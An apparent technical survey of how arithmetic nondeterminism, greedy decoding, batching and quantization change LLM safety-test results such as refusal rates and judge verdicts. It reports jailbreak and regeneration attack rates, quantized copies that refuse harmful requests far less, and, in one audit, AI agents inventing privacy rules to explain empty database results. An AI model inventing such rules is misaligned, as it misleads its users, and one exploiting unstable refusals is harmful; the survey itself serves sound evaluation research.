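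| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperatures this low affect only near ties. In the earlier example, "have" was about 0.12 logits behind "know". Sampling would choose it about 8% of the time at temperature 0.05 and 23% at 0.10. A token a full logit behind would be chosen less than once in 20,000 draws at either temperature.

The two estimates for gpt-4.1-nano differ by a factor of two because the reference models respond differently to temperature. A model whose leading tokens are often nearly tied varies a lot even at a low temperature, while a model with fewer near ties needs a higher temperature to vary as much. The tested model's near ties also affect the estimate, so two services with identical arithmetic noise could get different background temperatures. Averaging over more reference models would make the estimate steadier but wouldn't separate the effect of the noise from that of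 the tested model. The best reference is the same model on a deterministic stack, which Messina and Scotta allow for, but an outsider can set that up only if the weights are public.

The zero for claude-sonnet-4 means that 30 short answers never changed. The 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman were also identical for their first 102 tokens, so a test that stopped at 32 tokens would have given that server a zero. The measure can also miss errors that stay the same from run to run, so an analog chip with programming noise but negligible read noise would score zero.

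Messina and Scotta suggest reporting background temperature next to accuracy, and warn that a model's lead may be noise if it is smaller than the model's background temperature. But the two can't be compared directly, because no fixed rule converts a temperature into percentage points of accuracy. To learn how much a refusal rate varies, a safety tester has to measure it repeatedly.

### What greedy testing can hide

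Testers often use greedy decoding to remove sampling noise, but Miller advises against this. Suppose that on every prompt in a test, the model's first word has an 80% probability of being "Sorry" and a 20% probability of being "Sure", and that this word determines whether the model refuses. Greedy decoding would always choose "Sorry", so the measured refusal rate would be 100%, while a service that samples its answers would refuse about 80% of the time.

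Greedy decoding can raise or lower an average score compared with sampling. Song, Wang and colleagues, in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that it generally outperformed sampling on most of the tasks they tested. A greedy score therefore measures a different system, and a tester can't treat it as a less noisy estimate of how the sampled model behaves.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, turn this into a general attack on deterministic testing, aimed largely at Thinking Machines. If each sampled answer to a prompt is harmful with probability $q$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts is

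$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1%, a user who regenerates until they have 16 answers has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the greedy answer is safe, a greedy test records no risk for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that the strongest models look safest under greedy testing, and that such testing misses a larger share of their risk than it does for other models.

The paper's main table compares one greedy answer per prompt with eight sampled ones, counting a failure if any of the eight is harmful. With eight samples, the failure rate rises from 3% to 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 6% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 60% to 75% for the older Phi-2.

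This comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts, from one to eight. If every prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer, a 28% failure rate over eight attempts would mean about 4% per answer, only slightly above the 3% for greedy decoding. The table doesn't report the per-answer rate, which would be higher if the risk were concentrated in a few prompts. According to the caption of a plot of the same quantity, many models have a rate near zero with a single sample, which suggests that most of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

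The numbers are also probably not measurements. The table's caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", and the safety section doesn't give the number of prompts. According to the plot's caption, many models have failure rates between 10% and 30% after 16 or 32 samples, but in the table all but one are above 30% after eight. The failure rate can't fall as attempts are added, so these figures are hard to reconcile. The formula is sound, but the table is better read as an illustration of it than as evidence of how much risk greedy tests miss.

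The argument also doesn't count against exact arithmetic, because it is greedy decoding that hides the rare answers. With recorded seeds and a deterministic stack, a tester could draw eight answers to every prompt and replay each bit for bit. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept exact replay for regression tests, forensic work and scientific audits.

A safety report could give both rates. The per-answer rate describes what happens to someone who asks once, and the any-of-$k$ rate describes what a persistent attacker can get. A second laboratory should compare its result with the first laboratory's only if both used the same temperature and $k$.

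### What the error bars should cover

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware nondeterminism, sampling, the evaluation procedure, and random events in the test environment as sources of variability. An error bar from a single run usually leaves some of these out. According to the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which factors their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. Miller also recommends reporting the number of prompts and, if they come in groups, the number of groups.

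Coqueret and colleagues propose a reporting standard for randomness in published research. They note that running an open model locally gives more control, but reproducibility still depends on the complete hardware and software stack. A statistical report therefore needs to describe the stack as much as an exact one does, so that readers know which machines its rate applies to.

A July audit shows how far practice is from this advice. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested whether AI agents invent a privacy rule to explain why a database returned nothing. They did so once in 396 valid runs with neutral instructions and 15 times in 380 when the instructions mentioned privacy and security, which Singh calls a 15.6-fold increase. One more case in the neutral condition would have halved that factor, and a single token flip might have produced one.

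Singh gives a 95% interval of 2.2% to 6.4% for the higher rate. That interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 380 runs as independent. The runs came from only 30 prompts, each combined with four kinds of database failure and four models, and 9 of the 15 cases involved the same medical-records tool. Singh says that the hardware behind two of the models may not be deterministic and that the percentages for those models, which come from single runs, are estimates. Singh assumes that the two OpenAI models always give the same answer at temperature zero on the same infrastructure, but this did not hold for gpt-4.1-nano in Messina and Scotta's test.

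### Equal rates, different verdicts

Two runs can have the same refusal rate even if the model refused different requests in each. If a model independently fails to refuse each of 500 prompts with probability 5%, two runs will each have about 25 failures, but they'll typically share only one or two of them, and their results will differ on nearly 50 prompts. If the model always fails on the same 25 prompts, the two runs will match completely. The refusal rate is about 95% in both cases, but in the second the developer has 25 specific weaknesses to fix, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

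This kind of disagreement occurs even when only the judge is rerun. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on the same prompts and answers from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. The overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Refusals are probably easier to judge consistently than the quality of a chat answer, though Larsen's judge also sometimes changed its label for identical text. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends reporting both the average and the share of changed verdicts, and comparing any change of setup with an unchanged rerun. A tester who moves a model to a new chip could first rerun the test on the old chip to see how many verdicts change anyway.

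A stricter statistical standard would require the two laboratories to agree on the probability that the model refuses each prompt. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on one prompt less than 1% of the time takes about 300 answers without a failure, so a 500-prompt test would need about 150,000 answers. A tester could avoid most of this work by repeating only the most dangerous prompts, where a single failure matters far more.

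Rates are least useful after an incident. Suppose someone says that a model gave them working instructions for a weapon, and the company replies that it refuses 99.9% of such requests. Both statements can be true. If an investigator repeats the prompt 100 times and gets 100 refusals, the model could still fail on it up to 3% of the time. The investigator needs to know whether the reported answer came from this model and what led to it. An exact replay from the recorded seed and stack is much better evidence of that than any rate. On an analog chip, a seed can't reproduce the read noise, so the company would need to have saved the answer itself.

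## Whether a small arithmetic error stays small in the generated text

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit at each step, so a small arithmetic error either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with a different one. Most rounding errors have no effect on the text, but a few change everything after a certain word. A bound on the errors in the logits is therefore not even a rough bound on the differences between answers. This makes tolerance reproduction much less attractive to an investigator who can't replay an answer exactly and wants to show that another machine would have written nearly the same thing.

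### When an error changes a token

Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 0.05 at the start of the answer about the wifi. An error that raises both logits by 0.3 leaves the order alone, because only the difference between them matters. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the condition exactly. Let $z$ be the logits in one run, $\hat z$ the logits in another, and $a$ the token that the first run chooses. If there are no exact ties, the second run chooses a different token if and only if some other token $b$ satisfies

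$$(\hat z_b - z_b) - (\hat z_a - z_a) > z_a - z_b$$

The left side is how far the errors have moved $b$ relative to $a$, and the right side is $a$'s original lead over $b$. When $b$ is the runner-up, that lead is the top-two margin.

Nobody knows the errors in advance, but a simple model gives a rough chance of a flip. If the errors in the top two logits are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader is then

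$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the top-two margin and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Du and colleagues measured a $\sigma$ of about 0.026 between BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. With a margin of 0.05, the chance of a flip is about 9%. An answer with ten such steps has about a 60% chance of at least one flip. With a margin of 0.5, the chance is practically zero.

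At most steps, the model's top token is well ahead of the second. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen2.5 model in FP16 on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the margin between the top two tokens was below 0.05, and only 4% of all steps had a margin that small.

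The number format largely determines how small the margin must be for an arithmetic error to cause a flip. In the same model, the error in the margin had a standard deviation of 0.084 in BF16, 0.0105 in FP16 and 0.000012 in FP32. The BF16 error is eight times the FP16 error, which matches the ratio of the two formats' unit roundoffs. On one GPU, there were 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

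The Gaussian formula is only a guide, because real rounding errors are more regular than it assumes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got the same error statistics with batches of 16, 32 and 64, probably because the GPU added the numbers in the same order each time. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) examines speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute proposes several tokens and the model checks them all in one pass. Out of 2,700 texts, 161 differed from the output of ordinary greedy decoding, but they diverged at only 47 distinct points. A given prompt diverged at the same step, to the same token, whichever method proposed the tokens. So the 9% is best read as the share of steps with that margin that would flip when the stack changes, not as the chance that one particular step will flip on a rerun. Read noise on an analog chip fits the formula better, because it varies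 randomly from step to step.

BF16 also makes exact ties more common. With a spacing of 0.125, two logits that differ by 0.05 are rounded to either the same value or values one step apart. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) compared several ways of running a small Qwen3 model in BF16. Exact ties for first place occurred at only 1.5% of all steps, but at 39% of the points where two texts first diverged. The software has a fixed rule for breaking ties, but an error of one step in either logit can change which token is chosen.

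A tester who tries only one sequence length can easily conclude that a stack is deterministic when it isn't. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with sequences of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed the margins in BF16. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the margin at more than half of the steps.

### From one token to a whole answer

A flip rate of less than 1% per token still affects many answers, because an answer has many tokens. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, 32% of the texts from speculative decoding had diverged from the reference version, generated one token at a time, after 64 tokens, and 60% had after 128. Processing four prompts together changed 69% of the texts. Rerunning the reference version changed none of the 60 texts they checked. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports a similar pattern when only the batch size changed. In BF16, 2.1% of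 the pairs differed at the first token and 25% at the twentieth. In FP16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in FP32 nothing differed.

Flips are spread less evenly than the ten-step example assumes. In Khan and Kumar R's test on school mathematics problems, checking several tokens at once flipped 37 of 5,253 steps. If flips were spread evenly, that rate would change about 60% of 128-token answers. On a separate set of such problems, 41% changed, so near ties probably cluster in certain answers.

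Once an arithmetic error flips a token, a bound on that error, however tight, no longer limits how different the two finished answers can be. If one run begins with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure", the two machines compute logits for different inputs from then on, so their logits would differ even if all later arithmetic were exact. A model that writes one token at a time can't revise that first word, though some diffusion language models can revise earlier tokens.

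Diverged texts sometimes converge again. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of them later shared a run of at least eight tokens with the original. When Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, 59 of 100 TinyLlama answers diverged, and 24 of those 59 pairs also differed in length. The largest difference was 236 tokens, in answers limited to 256.

In Du and colleagues' tests, longer answers diverged about as often as shorter ones. With TinyLlama, 56% of outputs differed on competition problems, where answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and 59% differed on school problems, where the limit was 256. A larger Llama model showed the same pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that the rate had reached a plateau. But they changed the problems as well as the length, and used only 50 competition problems, so this is weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

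### Twelve ways to run the same test

The AIME experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how much these differences can affect a score. It tested four models, including two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 hardware and batch configurations, all with greedy decoding.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 (points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
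|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The reasoning models vary far more, partly because they write longer responses. They could use up to 32,768 tokens, while the other two models were limited to 2,048. Yuan and colleagues also found that the most likely next tokens in reasoning models are often nearly tied. FP16 rounds more finely than BF16, but it did not reduce the variation in one of the reasoning models.

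A large test can have a steady score while almost every transcript changes. On MATH500, which has 500 problems instead of 30, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by only about 1 point in BF16. The texts were no more stable than on the smaller test, and more than 90% of the answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. If changes in individual answers were unrelated, moving from 30 problems to 500 would by itself cut a 9-point spread in accuracy to about 2.

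Averaging over more sampled answers also makes the score steadier. With 16 answers per AIME problem, the same model's average accuracy varied across configurations by 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers, it varied by 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so at that point the number of samples mattered more than the number format.

Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16, converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication, and does all the calculations in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 answers then diverged, and the model used 34% less memory than with full FP32. LayerCast makes flips rare, but it does not limit their effects when they occur. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batching entirely, but LayerCast also reduces differences between types of GPU.

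### Tracing a flip to its source

Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU, using six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the task, 49% to 100% of the outputs differed between the formats, although repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs. Some of the differences came from the weights rather than the arithmetic, because the two formats round stored weights differently. When TinyLlama was run with every calculation in FP32 but with the two sets of 16-bit weights, 12% of its outputs still differed.

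To find out where flips arise, they followed the error through TinyLlama's 22 layers on 100 mathematics problems. The error after the last layer was about the same for answers that diverged (1.02) and answers that agreed (1.14). The average top-two margin, however, was 0.04 for answers that diverged and 5.7 for those that agreed. The study design partly accounts for this difference in margins, because a flip needs a small margin and the steps chosen for comparison were ordinary ones. The similarity in errors is more informative, since nothing in the design forced the errors to be equal.

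Du and colleagues then replaced one layer's output in the BF16 run with the corresponding output from the FP16 run, to see whether the token would switch to the FP16 choice. Replacing the output of an early or middle layer switched the token in about 36% of cases, compared with 65% for the last layer and 71% for the normalization after it. They conclude that the flip happens at the very end, where the model turns its internal vector into logits.

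Their own results suggest that errors in the stored keys and values also matter. When they gave the BF16 model the keys and values stored by the FP16 run, the token switched in 47% of cases. When each format recomputed the whole text from scratch, 25 of the 59 flips disappeared, so those flips depended on small errors left over from earlier tokens. Khan and Kumar R found the same in speculative decoding, where errors in the stored keys and values disturbed the ranking of tokens at least as much as errors in the current step.

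### Repairing only the close calls

If flips happen only at near ties, a server could use higher precision at those steps alone. Du and colleagues tested this by recomputing the logits in FP32 whenever the margin was below 0.001, which for BF16 logits of ordinary size means an exact tie. The recomputation occurred at about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. The share of identical TinyLlama outputs rose from 41% to 63% on school mathematics, and by 25 percentage points on each of two programming tests.

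The gain varied widely between models and machines. It was 36 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 8 for Mistral-7B and zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose outputs all diverged, most of them within the first nine tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B it was 3 points on one type of GPU and 20 on another. With eight requests in a batch, the repair produced no gain for TinyLlama. When one run used FP8, an 8-bit format, in every layer, 90% of outputs differed from BF16, and the repair recovered only 1 point. By the last step, the internal vectors already differed too much for more careful arithmetic to reconcile them.

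Using more FP32 sometimes reduced agreement. Recomputing the logits at every step gave 60% agreement instead of 63%, and also recomputing the normalization before them reduced it to 44%. Each recomputation can also cause a disagreement at a step that would otherwise have agreed.

Du and colleagues also tried a tie-break rule like the one Yao and colleagues suggest. They rounded the logits to the nearest 0.001 and broke ties in favor of the lower-numbered token, but agreement didn't change at all. Their rounding was much finer than the typical error of 0.026, so counting larger gaps as ties might have had some effect.

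Khan and Kumar R achieved complete agreement with a repair of this kind. Whenever the margin was 0.375 or less, they recomputed the stored keys and values for all the text generated so far, one token at a time, before choosing the next token. None of 100 answers then differed from the reference, but the model ran about seven times per token instead of once. When they repeated only the current step, without this recomputation, 58 of the 100 answers differed, compared with 61 with no repair.

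Their threshold may be more useful as a warning than as a repair. They set it using 42 prompts, and on 138 others, many from quite different tests, all 309 flips were at margins below it. A threshold set this way could show which refusals had margins wide enough to survive a change of stack, though this one covers only one small model on one type of GPU.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near ties by fine-tuning models with a penalty for small margins. On school mathematics, the share of answers that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. A safety tester would also have to test the fine-tuned model separately, because it is a new model.

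### Different words, same answer

Many near ties are between words that would serve equally well. In one of Khan and Kumar R's examples, a sentence about "the time when the speed" continues with "is" in one run and "changes" in the other. They also compared answers to multiple-choice science questions and found that the chosen letter changed in only 2 of the 192 answers whose wording differed. Some answers may have named their letter before the texts diverged, in which case it couldn't have changed. In the earlier test of a Qwen3 model under three levels of server load, far more texts changed than final answers did.

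Computer code gives a stricter check, because a program either passes its tests or fails. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Only 26.2% of the solutions were identical in BF16 and FP16, but 97.6% had the same test result. The model solved about half the problems, so two unrelated sets of solutions would have had matching results only about half the time.

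The same model was much less consistent on school mathematics. Of 100 problems, it got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, so changing the number format changed 19 verdicts while the score moved from 27% to 28%. That is roughly half the disagreement expected between two unrelated sets of answers with those scores, which would disagree on about 40 problems.

Competence may explain part of the contrast. A Llama model of similar size got 66% of the mathematics problems right, and only 2% of its verdicts changed. A model that knows how to solve a problem can probably reach the answer by several routes, while one that is partly guessing may not. But the Llama model's prompts were also formatted in a way that suited it better, and two models are too few to establish a rule. None of TinyLlama's HumanEval results changed between formats, but this agreement can mislead because the model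 solved only about one problem in 164.

Outcomes are much more stable than wording, which is a fair point in favor of tolerance. That stability comes from the task and the model, not from the error bound. The same difference in format changed 2.4% of one model's results on code and 19% of its results on mathematics, so a tester has to measure stability for each kind of test.

### Agents that work over many steps

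An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands and reading the results. It has more chances to diverge than a chatbot, and if it runs a different command, it gets different information back. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with 32 to 123 billion parameters on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They collected 60,000 runs, half at temperature zero.

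Greedy decoding did not make the scores steadier. In one setup at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems in each of ten repeats. Results on individual problems varied much more than the total scores. In the same setup, also at temperature zero, the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2 solved 35% of the problems on an average attempt but about 60% at least once in five attempts.

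In one pair of runs, for example, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then it planned to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

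Besides arithmetic, variation in the tools and their timing could have made the runs differ, and Devstral-2 ran on a commercial service that the experimenters did not control. With greedy decoding and the simpler of the two agent programs, the median pair of runs diverged after 32 tokens for Qwen3-32B and after 56 for a model derived from it. An agent has usually not called a tool by then, so the first difference probably came from the serving stack. Later differences could have come from the serving stack or the tools.

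Smaller agents show the same instability. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) describes tests of three models on tool-using tasks in Polish, with greedy decoding. An initial check on a single tool call had found identical outputs every time. In the full experiment, only 100 of 180 pairs of runs with the same prompt and tools gave identical output. In 43 of the other 80 pairs, the outputs differed at the first step. The pattern is consistent with rounding errors, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

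Changing the random seed has a comparable effect. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that scores on single-turn tool-calling tasks barely depended on the seed, while scores on multi-turn tasks deviated by up to about 3%. Changing the seed is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error, but once either changes a token, the model continues from the new text in the same way.

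## How often arithmetic error changes a safety verdict

Many changes in wording don't change the verdict. If one run begins "Sorry, I can't help" and another "I'm unable to help", the texts differ from the first word, but both are refusals. Verdict flips should therefore be rarer than changed texts, though estimates of their frequency vary widely. Kadadekar estimates a flip rate of about 0.16% when the batch size changes. Larsen ran each prompt five times with greedy decoding, and 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label.

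### Four studies of batching

Kadadekar's paper, which a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML accepted in 2026, combines four studies that all use greedy decoding. Study A gave three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters the same prompts one at a time and in batches of up to 32. An automatic scorer labelled the answers, and its label changed between the two conditions (a "flip") in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for capability controls, which were mostly multiple-choice questions on knowledge and science. The controls help show whether batching affects safety in particular or all answers equally.

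Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a longer account of Study A, describes a smaller rerun in which 7% to 11% of the texts changed with the batch size. Only about one in eight of the changed texts also changed label.

The scorer detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, and it made mistakes. On one prompt, it missed a refusal because of a curly apostrophe, which produced five false flips. A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as refusals that used other phrases. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) gives a slightly higher automatically scored flip rate for Study A, 0.6%. If 17/63 of those flips are real, the rate is 0.16%, or about one case in 600.

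That figure depends on one reviewer's judgment, and it leaves out any flip the scorer missed, because the reviewer read only the candidates it flagged. The correction also removes most of the apparent excess of safety flips over capability flips. An automatic scorer can read a multiple-choice letter more reliably than a refusal, so if the 0.14% for capability needs little correction, the safety and capability rates are almost the same.

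Study B extended the test to 15 models and found that safety flips were not generally more common than capability flips (the ratio was 0.94). Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across the models. The type of safety training did not predict a model's rate. The best predictor of that rate was the share of the model's answers whose text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a label can't change unless the text or the judge does. The share of changed answers is still a useful predictor because a tester can compare texts without a judge. Nobody reviewed these flips by hand. If the same share were false as in Study A, the highest rate would be about 0.6%.

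In Study C, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. The test showed no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the reviewed rate from Study A. The server's records also confirmed shared batches in only 22% of cases.

In Study C, 28 of the 31 flips went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Kadadekar gives a 95% interval of 75% to 97% for the unsafe share. That interval may be too narrow, because the same prompts appeared under several mixes of neighbours, so one fragile prompt could count more than once. The other studies don't show the same lean toward unsafe answers. In Study B, 159 flips went toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. In an audit of Study A, 26 of 44 flips were unsafe, which is compatible with an even split.

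Study D reran 55 candidate flips from Study A on an H100. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no label or text changed, so this result does not depend on the judge. This is good evidence that the standard kernels caused the 22 flips, but it can't show how common flips are because the candidates were chosen for their fragility. Study A had used a laptop GPU, and 33 of its candidates did not flip on the H100, so a list of fragile prompts from one machine may be a poor guide to which prompts are fragile on another.

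None of the four studies covers the very large models behind the main public services, or sampling at temperatures above zero.

### Flips at temperature zero

In Larsen's experiment, a prompt counted as flipped if its five answers did not all receive the same label. At temperature zero, 4.9% of prompts flipped with Gemma 3 12B, 5.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, 9.2% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% with Qwen 3 8B. At temperature 1, the rates ranged from 12.6% to 23.6%.

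Some of these flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen checked the prompts for which a model gave five identical responses, and found that the judge had given mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 but only 1 of 643 for Llama.

At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips therefore came from the judge rather than the model. The true number is probably higher, because the judge may also have been inconsistent on prompts whose texts varied. If it was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself, well over half the total. For Llama, the same calculation gives one or two flips out of about 45. These estimates are rough because texts that vary may be harder to judge. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models, including the one with the highest flip rate.

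Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent, but not completely. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1. Some borderline answers switched between pass and fail, with up to about 50% disagreement over 20 runs. At temperature zero, one or two of seven borderline items still got inconsistent verdicts. Tamba picked items near the boundary, so these results don't measure how often a typical verdict would change.

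A tester can measure judge noise by saving the answers and judging them again. Labeling each distinct text only once keeps identical answers from getting different labels, but the judge may still give different labels to two slightly different wordings of the same refusal.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Larsen and Kadadekar measured different things under different conditions:

| | Study A | Larsen |
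|---|---|---|
| What counts as a flip | One run alone differs from one run in a batch | Any difference among five runs |
| Labels for a harmful request | Refusal or not | Refuse, partial or comply |
| Prompts | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and tests of bias | 876 harmful requests, including 112 for copyrighted material |
| Models | Three, with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Four, with 7 to 12 billion parameters |
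| Number format | FP16 | Not stated |
| GPU | Laptop RTX 4080 | A100 |
| Longest answer | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Judge | Phrase matching, then one human reviewer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Labels are more likely to differ among five runs than between two. Larsen's averages imply that two greedy runs of the same prompt had different labels roughly 2% to 6% of the time, about half the published flip rates.

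Using a separate label for partial answers increases the number of flips. Over all temperatures, 24.9% of Larsen's prompts flipped with three labels, compared with 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. If the proportions are similar at temperature zero, two runs using only two labels would disagree on perhaps 1% to 4% of prompts.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. For the rerun of Study A, the experimenters chose 187 prompts per model, deliberately including many near the boundary between refusal and compliance. The automatic flip rate for safety prompts rose from 0.51% to 1.68%, which is within the adjusted range for Larsen's models.

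Larsen's set also contains many borderline requests. With Llama, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers across all temperatures had the same label. By comparison, 22% of requests about hacking were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. A model may have no settled policy on reciting song lyrics, so instability on copyright requests is weak evidence about how stable its answers to requests for weapons are.

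Hardware and number format probably explain some of the remaining difference. Larsen's models are normally run in BF16, which rounds more coarsely than FP16, and their answers could be twice as long. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

The last difference is human review, which cut Kadadekar's rate by almost three quarters. Nobody has reviewed Larsen's flips in the same way. So 0.16% is the better estimate for small FP16 models on a broad set of prompts, though it rests on only 17 cases. A tester who uses borderline prompts, longer BF16 answers and a model as judge should expect a few percent of verdicts to change on a rerun.

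### Lower-precision formats

Compressing a model's weights to fewer bits changes the model, so any effect on refusals is a repeatable shift, not run-to-run variation. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) first ran 100 prompts on each of two models and confirmed that repeating a greedy run changed nothing. Kaya then compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed copies. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue.

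Switching to the 8-bit copies changed the judge's label for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. No model's rate of harmful answers moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, and none of those shifts was statistically significant. Comparing only individual verdicts would have made the change in safety look serious.

The rate did change for some 4-bit copies. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0%. The judge probably missed harm in answers that reached the 128-token limit, and Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19 points (95% interval 6 to 33). Llama-3.2-3B's rate did not change on this test, but on 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, it complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better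 at recognizing harm.

To test whether any error of the same size would have had these effects, Kaya added random weight errors to six versions of each model. The average shift was close to zero, although individual versions of Llama shifted by between -7.3 and +6.5 points. Programming noise on an analog chip is also a random weight error. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error appeared to reverse the shift, and doubling the error made the shift larger. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors in the compressed file, which cannot be determined from the number of bits.

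*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger drops in refusals. In nine of 51 combinations of model and format, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to help choose the 4-bit values. Formats with about five bits or more changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points. A second judge relabeled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%, and none of the nine cases changed category.

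Serving software can have a similar effect without changing the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed only the stored keys and values in 11 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. No single number of bits was safe for every model.

Other evidence is more reassuring. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models and collected about 322,000 answers. For seven of the nine, attacks succeeded no more often against a 4-bit AWQ copy than against the original. SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, showed the clearest damage, with its attack success rate rising from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal consider high-temperature sampling the larger risk because it makes individual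 decisions much less stable even when the average barely changes.

These results can conflict even for one model and one quantization method. In Kadadekar's tests, an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy of a model with the same name complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make the copies. A safety result for "the 4-bit AWQ version" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the exact file.

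### Testing the stack that users get

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact stack that will serve the public, including its batch size and kernels. Kadadekar also recommends running capability controls with each safety test and reporting rare flips separately from the overall rate. Kadadekar would check the number format first, then batching, then the mix of requests in a batch.

A bad 4-bit copy of a model can have a refusal rate tens of percentage points lower than the original's, while batching changes a fraction of a percent of verdicts in most of Kadadekar's models. Banterhearts Research Lab puts the difference at a factor of 100, which is fair for the worst formats but not for the quantized copies that showed no measurable shift.

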